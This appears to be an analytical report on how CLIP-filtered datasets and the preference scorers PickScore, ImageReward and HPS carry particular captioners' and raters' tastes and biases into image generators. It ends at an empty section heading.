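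CLIP has no rater pool. Its nearest equivalent is the people who wrote the captions, and nobody outside OpenAI can say who they were. LAION-5B offers the best indirect evidence, because LAION published its full list of links and captions. The captions are alt text, which web pages supply in case an image can't be displayed. Screen readers read it aloud to blind users, and search engines use it to index pictures.

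Buschek and Thorp found that many captions in LAION-5B were written more for search engines than for screen readers. About 140 million image-caption pairs come from Shopify, where shop owners write alt text to rank higher on Google. Another 155 million come from Pinterest, which displays alt text as the caption, so users learned to write it. SlidePlayer, a site for sharing presentations, supplies 72 million and seems to fill in the alt text automatically from the words on each slide. One typical caption gives the product name and seller of a pair of heart-shaped sunglasses.

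These three sites account for only about 6% of LAION-5B, so they can't prove Buschek and Thorp's broader conclusion that the dataset shows the world as search engines present it. But that conclusion reasonably describes how the captions differ from ratings. A shop owner who writes "heart shaped sunnies" is choosing words that buyers will search for. CLIP's training treats that caption as the correct description of the picture, and every other caption in the batch as incorrect.

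### How CLIP chose the data for its successors

LAION wanted to give researchers an open version of the data that OpenAI had kept private. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) started with some 50 billion images from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and used OpenAI's CLIP to score how well each one matched its alt text. The team removed English pairs with a cosine similarity below 0.28, and used a multilingual version of CLIP with a cut-off of 0.26 for other languages. This removed around 90% of the pairs and left just under 6 billion.

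No human judged which image-text pairs belonged in *LAION-5B*. Its datasheet states that the builders employed no crowdworkers and that CLIP's score determined which pairs were included. It also warns that the filtering may amplify the biases of both CLIP and the web, and advises against using the dataset in any finished product.

Buschek and Thorp calculated that raising the cut-off by 0.01 would have removed 937,489,831 pairs, about 16% of LAION-5B. In the toy example, a 0.01 increase in the score changes the angle between the two vectors by about 0.6 degrees. The LAION team chose its cut-off by training a model on a sample of the data and checking the model's accuracy on benchmarks such as ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs.

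That number means that hundreds of millions of pairs in the dataset hardly differ, by CLIP's measure, from pairs that LAION threw away. Even a slight tendency to score one kind of caption lower would have excluded a great many pairs of that kind. This doesn't show that LAION chose a bad cutoff, because a filter that rejects 90% of the pairs will keep many that are close to the cutoff, wherever it is set. CLIP computes the score from the content of the images, so Buschek and Thorp go too far when they write that this content played no part in the selection.

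They also looked at the highest-scoring pairs. Most of those above 0.46 were pictures of words, with the same words as alt text. This probably helped SlidePlayer, whose captions repeat the text on the slides.

Developers then trained new CLIP models on the pairs that OpenAI's model had selected. Schuhmann and colleagues trained several on 400 million of LAION's pairs and came close to the accuracy of OpenAI's models. *Reproducible Scaling Laws for Contrastive Language-Image Learning* (2023) extended this to two billion pairs. The preference models PickScore and HPSv2 start from open CLIP models of this kind. Before any rater made a choice for PickScore, shop owners and other web users had written the captions, OpenAI had trained a model on a different set of captions, and LAION had used that model to decide which of the web's captions to keep.

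An open CLIP model inherits OpenAI's selection of image-caption pairs but learns from the captions directly. This only partly resembles distillation, in which a new model learns to imitate an old one, though Chuang, Li and colleagues (2025) make that comparison in *MetaCLIP 2*. *Reproducible Scaling Laws for Contrastive Language-Image Learning* reports that OpenAI's models and the open ones improve at different rates as they grow, even with identical architectures, and attributes the difference to the training data.

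### Which pairs pass the filter

*Who's in and who's out?* (2024), by Hong, Kohno and colleagues, is the most detailed audit of CLIP as a filter. They took 12.8 million image-text pairs from CommonPool, a collection of web images for researchers comparing filtering methods. They followed the usual practice of keeping the 30% with the highest CLIP scores, then compared how often different kinds of pair passed.

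Language made a large difference. English captions made up 35.5% of a random sample, and 48% of them passed. If 30% of the whole sample passed, then about 20% of the non-English captions did, and English captions made up about 57% of those that passed. Spanish, Dutch, French, Catalan, German and Portuguese had the next-highest pass rates. The gap is unsurprising because the model learned from English captions, but it matters to anyone who uses a CLIP-filtered dataset as a sample of the world's pictures.

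Pass rates also varied by location. Among large websites, most of those with the highest pass rates were western, and most of those with the lowest were not. When Hong and colleagues looked only at English captions, the gap between western and other countries shrank and appeared in only some of the comparisons. Language therefore seems to explain much of the western advantage, but perhaps not all of it.

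Captions with words such as "gay", "lesbian" and "transgender" passed the filter far less often than captions with other identity words. The results for gender depend on how it is measured. Captions containing "woman" or "women" passed 61% of the time, twice the overall rate. But Hong and colleagues also used Amazon's face-analysis software to guess the gender of people in the pictures. By that measure, pictures of a single man outnumbered pictures of a single woman by 42% before filtering and by 64% afterwards, which implies pass rates of about 29% for men and 25% for women.

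These two results are compatible. A caption with the word "woman" is likely to describe what is visible, and CLIP scores such captions highly. Most pictures of women have captions about something else, such as a name, an event or a dress. The same reasoning might explain part of the low rate for "gay" and "lesbian", since a photograph seldom shows a person's sexuality.

Hong and colleagues grouped faces by how similar their CLIP vectors were to those of photographs of people who had stated their race. Pictures in the Asian group passed the filter least often, followed by the white, Latino and Black groups, which isn't the pattern one would expect from a filter that favours the majority. Because CLIP also did the grouping, these results reflect how its vectors are arranged more than they reflect the people in the pictures.

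Stock photo agencies had the highest pass rate of any type of website, 20 percentage points above the next category. They write literal captions because their customers search for pictures by describing what they show. A pass rate therefore depends on both how well people caption their pictures and how well CLIP recognizes them. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that some groups may appear more often on sites with good alt text, and they don't claim that CLIP causes every gap. An auditor could separate the effect of captioning from that of CLIP by showing rejected pairs from different countries to people who know the places and languages, and counting how many of the captions were accurate.

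### English captions and worldwide ones

In *No Filter* (2024), Pouget, Beyer and colleagues come closer to showing cause, because they trained their own models and changed only the data. They used SigLIP, a close relative of CLIP with a different loss. They trained one version on English image-caption pairs only and another on pairs from all over the world, with the captions translated into English. They trained each version three times, on 10 billion pairs each time, to check that the differences weren't due to chance.

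The English-only models tended to mistake foreign landmarks for similar ones in English-speaking countries. They took the Milad Tower in Tehran for the CN Tower in Toronto, and São Paulo's cathedral for a basilica in Montreal. Training on worldwide data raised accuracy on landmarks by 5.6 points. It also helped with household objects in Dollar Street, a collection of photographs from homes at different income levels in 63 countries. But it lowered accuracy by 2.1 points on ImageNet and by about 5 points on a standard test of matching photographs to captions.

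That loss helps explain why English-only data stayed in use so long. ImageNet's pictures come mostly from a few western countries, and developers use it, among other benchmarks, to judge both models and filters. Someone who picks training data by its ImageNet results will tend to pick the English pairs, because those give better scores.

The English filter is only a small part of the problem, though. The English-only model recognized 29.9% of the objects from the poorest homes in Dollar Street and 62.4% of those from the richest. Training on worldwide data narrowed that gap only from 32.5 points to 27.4.

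In July 2025, Chuang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, removed the need to choose between English and other languages with MetaCLIP 2, which repeats OpenAI's recipe in more than 300 languages. It uses word lists from each language's Wikipedia and balances common and rare subjects within each language, and it doesn't use a CLIP model to filter the pairs. English makes up 44% of the data. The table gives the accuracy of both teams' models in percent. The teams used different models and test set-ups, so the two SigLIP columns can be compared only with each other, and so can the two MetaCLIP 2 columns.

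| Test | SigLIP, English | SigLIP, worldwide | MetaCLIP 2, English | MetaCLIP 2, worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 70.4 | 68.2 | 80.4 | 81.3 |
| Landmarks | 43.8 | 49.5 | 52.8 | 69.0 |
| Dollar Street | 48.5 | 50.0 | 37.2 | 37.9 |
| GeoDE (everyday objects from six regions) | 91.8 | 92.8 | 93.4 | 93.4 |

The worldwide MetaCLIP 2 no longer does worse on ImageNet than the English version, but it was trained on 2.3 times as many image-text pairs. When both were trained on the same number, the worldwide version scored about a point lower, and a smaller worldwide model did worse than its English counterpart even with the extra training.

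Landmarks improved by 16 points, but the results for household objects barely changed. Chuang and colleagues describe the gains in cultural diversity as significant, which is true of landmarks but hard to see in the other two rows. One plausible reason for the difference is that people everywhere post captioned photos of their cathedrals and towers, but few do the same for their stoves. If so, adding languages can't fill the gap, because few such captions exist in any language.

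MetaCLIP 2 also does better on questions in languages other than English. On a multiple-choice test about pictures, an open CLIP model trained on LAION-5B scored 56.1% in English and 48.2% in local languages. MetaCLIP 2 scored 61.5% and 57.4%, so the gap between English and local languages was about half as large.

None of this changes the scorers that developers have already downloaded. A preference model keeps the backbone it started with, and its developers would have to retrain it to benefit from a better one. CLIP-filtered data also remains in use. MONET, the training set that Aubin and colleagues released in 2026, includes images from LAION-5B.

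### Does a match score measure only description?

A defender of CLIP could accept all of these findings and still object that they concern mistakes, not taste. People can reasonably disagree about whether a picture is beautiful, but there is a right answer to whether it shows the Milad Tower, and a better model will give that answer more often. On this view, a match score doesn't carry anyone's preferences into a generator, and it matters little who wrote the captions.

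Some of Hessel and colleagues' results support this. They tested CLIPScore on pairs of captions for which people had picked the better one. When both captions were written by humans but one was wrong for the picture, CLIPScore agreed with the majority 99.3% of the time. When both were correct, it agreed only 56.5% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. So CLIPScore picked up errors very well, and people's preferences among correct captions hardly at all. (The people in this test saw a reference caption instead of the picture, so it measures preferences only roughly.)

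The defence also explains a result that critics present as a failure. *Exposing Blindspots* (2025) tracked images of different countries through five rounds of editing by AI models. People's ratings of quality fell by 44.2%, while the average CLIPScore rose slightly, from 3.0 to 3.2 on the paper's scale. An image can lose much of its quality and still show what the prompt names. A developer who relied on CLIPScore to catch the decline would have been misled because they used it for something it doesn't measure.

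The defence is weaker where description itself is the issue, because CLIP is poor at some parts of it. According to *When Cultures Meet* (2025), CLIPScore is largely insensitive to word order and negation, and favours large or central objects. A picture of a wedding toast may therefore score well for a prompt that asks for a wedding without alcohol.

Descriptions also tend to leave out what people take for granted. For *CulturalFrames*, Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues (2025) generated 3,637 images of everyday situations in ten countries, such as greetings, family meals and religious ceremonies. Three people from the relevant country rated each image. They rated its match to the prompt and its quality separately, and said whether any fault lay in something the prompt stated or only implied. A prompt for a couple exchanging vows at their Hindu wedding doesn't mention a priest or a sacred fire,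 but someone who knows such weddings expects both.

In Canada, Germany, Poland and Brazil, about two-thirds of the raters' comments concerned things the prompt had stated. In Japan and Iran, only about a third did, and most were about missing rituals, clothing or settings. A scorer that checked the stated words perfectly would thus catch most of the complaints from Canada and miss most of those from Japan. A generator tuned with it would serve Canadians better, even though the scorer had no built-in bias toward Canada. Each country had its own raters, so some of the difference between countries may come from how they tend to comment.

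Nayak and colleagues found that CLIPScore consistently did worse than the better scorers at predicting the raters' judgments. The best scorer for prompt matching reached a correlation of 0.31 with those judgments, but the raters' own judgments correlated at only 0.38 with one another. Even people from the same country often disagreed about whether a picture matched its description, which weakens the claim that matching has a right answer.

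Some researchers use CLIP to measure cultural fit by comparing an image with a sentence stating that it is culturally relevant to a given region. *CuRe* (2025) points out that this works only if CLIP was trained on enough images of objects from that region, paired with the region's name. For a dish or garment that few people have captioned, a low score may mean either that the image is wrong or that CLIP never learned what the object looks like.

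Findings by Hong and colleagues also challenge the defence. Captions with words such as "technology" and "career" passed the filter more often when they also mentioned men, and captions with "queen" and "valentines" more often when they mentioned women. If CLIP measured only accuracy, these pairings should matter only if the captions differed in accuracy. But Hong and colleagues listed the words with the widest gaps out of a large number, and the list for men also includes "Texas" and "comfortable", so some of the gaps are probably due to chance.

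The defence fails most clearly when a developer uses the score as a filter. LAION's cut-off removed pictures whose captions scored badly, so an image generator trained on the rest never saw them. A photograph of a family meal with the caption "Sunday at grandma's" may be more interesting than a stock photo labelled "family eating dinner at table", but the stock photo is much more likely to pass. Filtering this way turns a measure of literal description into a rule about which pictures are worth learning from, though nobody involved ever judged whether they were.

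Better scorers exist, but they are slower. *Debiasing Text-to-Image Evaluation via Implicit Cultural Alignment Reward Modeling* (2026) presents one trained on people's choices between culturally right and wrong images. In one example, it gives a lower score to a picture with an unnatural depiction of Japanese taiko drums, though three such examples can't establish how reliable it is. It takes 0.21 seconds per image, compared with 0.01 for CLIPScore. Scoring the 50 billion pairs that LAION started with would take a single machine about 330 years instead of 16. The new scorer also relies on human raters, which CLIP did not, and this raises the question of who they are.

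## PickScore, ImageReward and HPS: three rater pools for image preference

In the spring of 2023, three teams released PickScore, ImageReward and the Human Preference Score (HPS), which are scorers fitted to people's choices between AI-generated images. Each team presented its scorer as a measure of general human preference, but the three groups of raters had little in common. PickScore's data came from internet users making pictures for themselves, and ImageReward's came from trained annotators with a rulebook. The data for HPS came first from the chat logs of Discord users and later from hired workers.

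### PickScore: people making their own pictures

*Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) describes a web app where people typed a prompt, received two images, and picked one or declared a tie. The app kept replacing the losing image with a new one until the user changed the prompt. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) quotes the app's instruction as "Click the image you personally prefer."

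The team found users through Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit. In the training set, 4,375 users made 583,747 choices for 37,523 prompts, or about 133 choices per user and 16 per prompt. All the images came from Stable Diffusion 2.1, early versions of Stable Diffusion XL, and Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0, an adapted version of Stable Diffusion 1.5.

Because the winning image stays on the screen, one good picture can appear in many consecutive examples. Kirstain and colleagues therefore gave each example less weight the more often its prompt occurred. As a result, users influenced PickScore much more by writing many different prompts than by making many choices for the same one.

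Kirstain and colleagues argue that these users make better judges than paid workers because they know what they had in mind when they wrote the prompt, while a worker can only guess. That is a real advantage, but the team published nothing about the users' age, gender, education or country. Users logged in with a Gmail or Discord account. The team banned people who clicked unreasonably fast or generated explicit images, and it capped each user at 1,000 interactions, a limit it raised from time to time. The paper's sample prompts include a ninja teddy bear, a galactic squid towering over the Earth, and Darth Vader. This is close to the "nerdy" taste that Pressman expected of the Discord users who supplied the Simulacra ratings.

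### ImageReward: trained annotators with a rulebook

Xu and colleagues instead hired annotators, who made an average of 15 comparisons for each of 8,878 prompts that other people had written. The prompts and images came from DiffusionDB, a public collection of what Stable Diffusion users had typed and received on Discord.

In their appendix on recruitment, Xu and colleagues write that they followed labour law and paid market wages. They don't give the number of annotators, or their age, gender or country. The written guide for annotators offers the best clue to the last of these. Annotators saw the prompts with a machine translation into Chinese, and one of the guide's sample questions concerns nudity in "the Chinese cultural environment". (The answer allows it in art if the prompt calls for it, but not for real people.)

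Another sample question is what to do about prompts full of western references and artists' names. The guide suggests searching for pictures online, or judging the image as a whole if the unfamiliar words don't seem to matter. This must have come up often, since about 15% of the prompts in DiffusionDB name the fantasy illustrator Greg Rutkowski. A rater who had never heard of him may have judged whether a picture looked enough like his work.

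For most tasks, the guide also required annotators to put realism and harmlessness above fit to the prompt when these conflicted, and it counted an image as harmful if it caused psychological discomfort. An annotator who followed this closely could rank a tame monster above a frightening one, even when the prompt asked for horror. The software also prevented annotators from submitting a ranking that contradicted their own ratings of the images.

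In ImageReward's training data, one annotator handled each prompt and an inspector checked the work, so second opinions are rare. The researchers' own judgments matter more than the term "rater pool" implies, because the researchers wrote the guide and hired annotators partly for agreeing with them. For the test set, they chose 466 prompts from the annotators who agreed with them most. ImageReward predicted 65.1% of the choices in that set, and it might do worse on a random selection of its annotators.

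This approach at least lets outsiders read the rules. Xu and colleagues published the whole guide, so a critic can point to a specific line, such as the one about eating noodles by hand. Outsiders have no such access to the criteria Pick-a-Pic's users had in mind.

### HPS: chat logs, contractors and a crowd

*Better Aligning Text-to-Image Models with Human Preference* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) based the first version of HPS on the history of a Discord channel where people generated images by sending prompts to a bot. The bot usually returned four images, and a user could send one back for refinement. The researchers counted that image as preferred and the others as rejected, which gave them 25,205 choices by 2,659 users. The users made these choices while generating images, without being asked to rate anything, but they may have sent back the image with the most promise, which isn't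 always the one that looks best.

The second version used paid workers. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Human Preference Score v2*, hired 50 contractors to rank images and seven to check the rankings. Of these 57 people, 32 were women, 37 were between 25 and 35 years old, and 50 had a college or university education. The people ranking images earned 20 yuan an hour, which was less than three dollars. (The paper's checklist gives this figure, although its datasheet states that the annotators preferred not to disclose their pay.)

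For each training prompt, one contractor ranked four images, which gives six pairwise comparisons. The 107,515 rankings produced 645,090 comparisons, or about 12,900 for each of the 50 rankers. Each ranker supplied 2% of the training data on average, compared with 0.02% for each Pick-a-Pic user.

The instructions made "universal and personal aesthetic appeal" the first criterion. Contractors had to rank an attractive, realistic image above a blurry or badly distorted one, even if the distorted one fitted the prompt better. They considered the prompt mainly when two images looked about equally good. In one of the guide's examples, the prompt is for a cat with two horns, and the better-looking cat wins even though it has elf ears instead of horns.

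Wu and colleagues also used ChatGPT to remove artists' names, websites and remarks on quality from many of the prompts, because these details were often contradictory and hard for annotators to follow. One user had asked for the goddess Isis as a Renaissance oil painting, and ChatGPT reduced this to a regal depiction of Isis. The rewriting made the task clearer, but it meant that the contractors judged images against requests no user had made.

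*HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) used a much larger pool of raters for the third version. Between 9 and 19 people judged each new pair. To qualify, they had to match at least 16 of 20 answers on a test that 20 professional artists had set. Their instructions were to weigh detail, artistry and aesthetics, and not to judge only by fit to the prompt.

Ma and colleagues then kept only the new pairs with a confidence score above 95%. A pair on which eight of nine people agreed scored 98%, so the score isn't simply the share who agreed. HPSv3 therefore learned mostly from judgments that nearly all the raters shared, and it has to extrapolate to pairs on which tastes differ.

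An earlier scorer influenced what this crowd saw. Ma and colleagues wanted good photographs to set an upper limit on quality, but found the LAION predictor gave oil paintings much higher scores. So they retrained it on 20,000 newly rated images and used the new version to select the photographs, many of them from the stock photo site Unsplash.

The new crowd supplied only 43% of HPSv3's 1.52 million training pairs. Another 23% came from Pick-a-Pic, 16% from the HPS v2 contractors, 10% from users of the image generator Midjourney and 8% from ImageReward's annotators. A developer who moves from PickScore to HPSv3 still relies partly on the judgments of Pick-a-Pic users.

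### Which facts about the raters are missing

| Scorer | People who chose | Published facts about them | Missing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 4,375 app users | Where the team found them, how they logged in | Age, gender, education, country, ethnicity |
| ImageReward | Company annotators | 95.8% with college-level education | Number, age, gender, country, ethnicity |
| HPS v2 | 57 contractors | Gender, age band, education, employment, pay | Country, ethnicity |
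| HPSv3 (new pairs) | A crowd, 9 to 19 per pair | Gender, age band, some occupations | Number, education, country, ethnicity |

No team published its raters' country or ethnicity, the most useful facts for judging cultural skew. The yuan wages and the machine-translated prompts strongly suggest that HPS v2's contractors, like ImageReward's annotators, worked in China.

Ma and colleagues give conflicting accounts of what they knew about HPSv3's annotators. In one part of the supplement, they report that 56% were women and 89% were between 18 and 40, and add that this group captures the preferences of "fashion-conscious consumers" well. In the section on limitations, they write that they didn't collect or use information on age, ethnicity, professional expertise or cultural background.

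Wu and colleagues didn't record which contractor made which choice, so nobody can check whether male and female contractors chose differently. Pick-a-Pic's data include anonymous user IDs, which would let a researcher compare individuals, but no information about who those individuals are.

The word "expert" doesn't help either, because every team uses it loosely. Wu and colleagues list their annotators as experts in a table but describe them in the text as "average annotators rather than experts". Ma and colleagues use the word for a crowd that includes students and freelancers. The "human experts" in the Pick-a-Pic paper were friends and colleagues of the researchers, according to a footnote.

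### How often raters agree, and what "superhuman" means

Two HPS v2 contractors agreed on 78.1% of the pairs in their test set, while two ImageReward annotators agreed on 65.3% of theirs. The HPS v2 rate was higher mostly because the pairs were easier, not because the contractors had more uniform taste. Their test images came from nine generators of very different quality, plus some photographs. When one image came from Stable Diffusion 2.0 and the other from GLIDE, a much weaker model, the contractors agreed 93.1% of the time. When the images came from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0, they agreed 65.2% of the time. ImageReward's images also came from Stable Diffusion, so the two pools agreed at about the same rate on comparable images.

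Xu and colleagues report that a single ImageReward annotator agreed with the majority of annotators only 53.9% of the time, which is less often than with another individual. This is odd because a majority should normally be easier to agree with, as it was in the HPS v2 data (85.0%, compared with 78.1% for another individual). The 53.9% may reflect an unusual calculation or an error, so it is safer not to rely on it.

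Ma and colleagues report average agreement of 76.5% for their own data and 59.9% for the HPS v2 data. Wu and colleagues found 78.1% for the HPS v2 data, so the two teams were probably measuring different things.

Pick-a-Pic's users each judged images for their own prompts, so the dataset has no measure of agreement between users. Kirstain et al. instead asked friends and colleagues to predict the users' choices. These "experts" scored 68.0% and PickScore scored 70.5%, which the researchers call "superhuman performance". The test had 500 examples, so PickScore led by only 12 or 13, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

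A larger lead wouldn't show that PickScore has better taste than people, either. As Kirstain and colleagues point out, the experts didn't know what the user had wanted. Their own preferences also made it harder to predict a stranger's. A scorer trained on thousands of people learns roughly what the average person picks, which is often the best guess about someone unknown. Wu and colleagues give the same explanation for why HPS v2, at 83.3%, agreed with their contractors more often than the contractors agreed with one another.

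### Each scorer suits its own raters

On the same 500 Pick-a-Pic examples, ImageReward scored 61.1% and the LAION predictor 56.8%, exactly the score for random guessing. Chance is above 50% because of how the test treats ties. A scorer gets one point for matching the user's answer, half a point if only one of the two says "tie", and nothing otherwise. If a share t of the users' answers are ties, a program that always answers "tie" gets

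score = t + (1 − t)/2 = (1 + t)/2

This equals 56.8% when t is 13.6%, or 68 of the 500 examples.

This rule probably explains why the LAION predictor matches chance exactly. Kirstain and colleagues let each scorer declare a tie when its scores for two images were close, using the cut-off that worked best for that scorer on separate examples. A scorer that never declares a tie gets a(1 − t) + t/2, where t is the share of pairs the user called a tie and a is the scorer's accuracy on the rest. It beats a program that always answers "tie" only if a is above 0.5/(1 − t), or about 58%. For a weaker scorer, the best cut-off may be one that makes every pair a tie. So the LAION predictor might have been right on, say, 57% of the pairs where the user had a preference and still scored 56.8%.

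The LAION predictor also doesn't use the prompt, so it can give a high score to a lovely picture of a dog when the prompt asked for a cat. It did much better with the HPS v2 contractors, matching 76.8% of their choices. ImageReward, which does use the prompt, matched 74.0%. This fits the contractors' instructions, which put looks before matching the prompt. But the pairs were also easier, as CLIP, which scores only how well an image matches its prompt, rose from 57.1% on ImageReward's test to 65.1% on HPS v2's.

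Comparisons between the released scorers can't show how much the raters matter, because the scorers also have different backbones. PickScore and HPS v2 use CLIP, ImageReward uses a related model, BLIP, and HPSv3 uses Qwen2-VL, which can discuss images in text. Ma and colleagues controlled for this by training the HPSv3 model separately on each of the older datasets and measuring the percentage of choices it predicted correctly.

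| Training data | ImageReward test | Pick-a-Pic test | HPS v2 test | HPSv3 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 65.5 | 64.4 | 80.5 | 63.4 |
| Pick-a-Pic | 61.0 | 70.6 | 80.2 | 64.9 |
| HPS v2 | 62.6 | 64.4 | 82.3 | 66.6 |
| HPSv3's mixture | 66.8 | 72.8 | 85.4 | 76.9 |

Each of the three older datasets gives better results on its own test than the other two do. On ImageReward's test, the model trained on ImageReward's data beats chance by 15.5 points, and the one trained on Pick-a-Pic beats it by 11, nearly a third less. The pools' preferences differ enough to matter, but they also overlap a lot. HPSv3's mixture does better on ImageReward's test than ImageReward's own data, which make up only 8% of the mixture, so the other raters' choices must have helped, or at least done little harm.

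This experiment holds the backbone fixed, but the images, prompts, instructions and amount of data still vary along with the raters. To isolate the effect of the raters, someone would have to give every pool the same pairs and instructions.

Unsurprisingly, each team found its own scorer to be the best. Kirstain and colleagues ranked 45 versions of image generators by their users' choices and checked how closely each scorer's ranking matched. PickScore had a correlation of 0.79, the first HPS 0.67 and ImageReward 0.49. Xu and colleagues had each scorer pick the best of 64 images, then had people compare the picks with ordinary output from Stable Diffusion 1.4. ImageReward's picks won 73.3% of the time, PickScore's 72.2% and HPS's 67.2%. Ma and colleagues put HPSv3 first with a correlation of 0.94, followed by HPS v2 at 0.87, PickScore at 0.81 and ImageReward at 0.77. All of these results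 could be correct, but a developer can learn little from them about which scorer is best for users in Lagos.

It is harder to say whether the instructions caused particular preferences, because people may be drawn to the prettier picture whatever the instructions. *Learning Sampling Parameters for Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that HPSv3 favours beautiful images that don't follow the prompt, which is roughly what its annotators' instructions would lead one to expect. But Kirstain and colleagues noticed that PickScore sometimes does this too, and their users had no such instruction. Wording may still have a small effect. Mannering and colleagues suggest it as one reason why ImageReward, whose guide has the least about beauty, favours attractive faces less than the other preference models do.

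### Who trains on these scorers now

The clearest case of a developer reporting that it used one of these scorers to train its own product is LongCat-Video, a video generator from the Chinese company Meituan. The *LongCat-Video Technical Report* (2025) describes using HPSv3 to reward visual quality, although HPSv3's raters had judged only still images. The developers scored each frame against the fixed prompt "A high-quality image" and averaged the scores. They also scored frames against the video's caption and used the highest-scoring 30%. HPSv3 on its own pushed the generator towards static videos, so they added a separate reward for motion.

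To reward LongCat-Video for matching its text prompts, Meituan's developers adapted VideoAlign, a publicly available video scorer, using labels from their own annotators. LongCat-Video therefore reflects both the judgments already in VideoAlign and those of Meituan's annotators. *Manifold-Aware Exploration for Reinforcement Learning in Video Generation* (2026) also uses VideoAlign as the reward to train the video generator HunyuanVideo 1.5.

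Other developers' rewards are harder to trace to their raters. *Video Generation Models* (2026), a survey, describes ByteDance's Seedance 1.0 as trained on several rewards for prompt following, plausible motion and visual fidelity, but does not identify the people who judged these qualities.

Most of the documented use comes from researchers who take an existing generator and train it further:

- **PickScore** is the reward for "human preference alignment" in *Alleviating Sparse Rewards by Modeling Step-Wise and Long-Term Sampling Effects* (2026).
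- **HPS v2** is a reward in *Aligning One-Step Generative Models with Reward-Weighted Transport Distillation* (2026), which trains generators that make an image in a single step. The prompts for its preference experiments come from Pick-a-Pic.
- **HPSv3** appears in *HPSv3++* (2026) as the reward for Stable Diffusion XL, FLUX.1-dev and Qwen-Image, next to a proposed successor that gave better results overall.

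These experiments show that the scorers are still in use. They don't show whether the companies behind FLUX or Qwen-Image used them in training, or which scorers, if any, Google and OpenAI use for their image generators. Mannering and colleagues write that most models on the open-weight leaderboard of Arena, a site where visitors vote on AI outputs, have had some training on human preferences. That training could have used a public scorer, a private one, or human choices with no scorer. Ma and colleagues restrict HPSv3 to noncommercial use, which may discourage some companies from adopting it.

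Developers with access to more votes can train their own scorer. Besides PickScore, Ban and colleagues used a scorer they had trained on about 5 million votes from Arena, nearly nine times as many choices as in PickScore's training set. Arena's visitors cast these votes between April 2025 and June 2026 on images from more than 100 generators. Like Pick-a-Pic's users, they wrote their own prompts and chose between two results, but the images were far more recent.

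Some researchers now use an AI model as the judge. *Learning Sampling Parameters for Diffusion Models* rejects HPSv3 as its main reward and has Google's Gemini 3 Flash compare the images instead. Gemini compares each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, because its choice can depend on which image comes first.

The age of the public scorers may become a bigger problem than their raters' taste. PickScore's raters chose between images from early 2023, many of which presumably had obvious flaws such as distorted hands. A scorer can do well on such pairs by detecting flaws, but that helps much less with two nearly flawless images from FLUX.2. PickScore's accuracy falls from 79.8% on the HPS v2 test to 65.6% on the HPSv3 test, which includes images from newer generators. The two tests also used different raters, so the age of the images may explain only part of the drop.

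## Attractive faces: one bias followed from raters to generated images

PickScore, HPS v2 and HPSv3 learned from very different raters, but all three tend to give higher scores to attractive faces. Mannering and colleagues looked for this preference in people who rank images, in the scorers, and in images from generators optimized for a score. They ran separate experiments for each stage, so the links between the stages are partly inferred.

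### How looks affect judgments of quality

The researchers recruited 51 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and kept 47 after excluding those who gave incomplete responses or withdrew consent. Each participant ranked the four faces in each of 20 sets. The instructions described all the faces as AI-generated, but two in each set were photographs from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits. Afterwards, participants rated every face from 0 to 100 for attractiveness, trustworthiness and familiarity.

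The deception helped to separate attractiveness from image quality. People may find a badly generated face both unattractive and low in quality, which isn't evidence of a bias towards attractive people. Photographs have no generation errors, so the researchers compared only the two photographs in each set, subtracting the attractiveness rating of the lower-ranked one from that of the higher-ranked one. They averaged these differences for each participant and tested whether the averages tended to be above zero.

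Faces that participants found attractive ranked higher, both among people who ranked by "aesthetic preference" (p = 0.0006) and among people who ranked by "image fidelity/quality" (p = 0.0018). A p-value is the chance of a result at least this strong if attractiveness had nothing to do with the rankings. Faces that participants found trustworthy also ranked higher, though the evidence was weaker, and familiarity made no significant difference.

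The study's photographs can still differ in quality. None has CelebA-HQ's "Blurry" label, but flattering light can make both a photograph and the face in it look better. The order of the tasks is another weakness, because someone who has just ranked a face first may then rate it as more attractive.

Two psychology experiments each avoid one of these problems. Gulati, Martínez-Garcia and colleagues (*What is beautiful is still good*, 2024) showed 2,748 people photographs with or without a beauty filter, and nobody saw both versions of the same person. The filter made people look more attractive, and raters also judged them more intelligent, trustworthy, sociable and happy. Psychologists call this the attractiveness halo effect.

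In *Too beautiful to be fake*, Makowski, Te and colleagues (2025) collected attractiveness ratings for 109 faces before telling participants that about half of the faces were AI-generated, although all were real. Participants tended to judge the more attractive faces to be real, though the effect depended on gender. However, Makowski and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which attractive artificial faces seemed less real, so the evidence is mixed. Neither experiment measured perceived image quality, so the 47 participants remain the most direct evidence.

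### A simulated leaderboard

Arena and similar sites turn votes between two images into Elo ratings, the system used for chess players. If one competitor leads another by d points, the formula predicts this share of wins:

share of wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Mannering and colleagues used their participants' rankings to simulate such a leaderboard 10,000 times, with photographs competing against generated faces. In one version they picked unattractive photographs (average rating 34.1) and attractive generated faces (67.9). In the other they picked attractive photographs (63.5) and less attractive generated faces (53.7).

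| Instruction | Unattractive photographs against attractive generated faces | Attractive photographs against less attractive generated faces |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | Generated faces lead by 117 | Generated faces lead by 3 |
| Aesthetic preference | Generated faces lead by 131 | Photographs lead by 24 |
| Both groups together | Generated faces lead by 124 | Photographs lead by 12 |

A lead of 124 points means winning about 67% of the time. A straight line through the two combined results would put generated faces about 19 points ahead at equal attractiveness, so being real seems to have given photographs no advantage.

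This supports the view that attractiveness largely decided the winner. But it weakens another of the paper's claims, that people prefer attractive faces even in lower-fidelity images. Perhaps participants couldn't see any difference in fidelity. An AI-image detector did rate the generated faces as more likely to be fake in 87 of the 100 sets, but it may rely on traces that people don't notice.

The 124 points are also not an estimate of the distortion on Arena. The simulation used only faces, chosen to differ widely in attractiveness, while Arena's visitors ask for all kinds of pictures. Mannering and colleagues present the result as a possible vulnerability.

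### The effect of instruction wording

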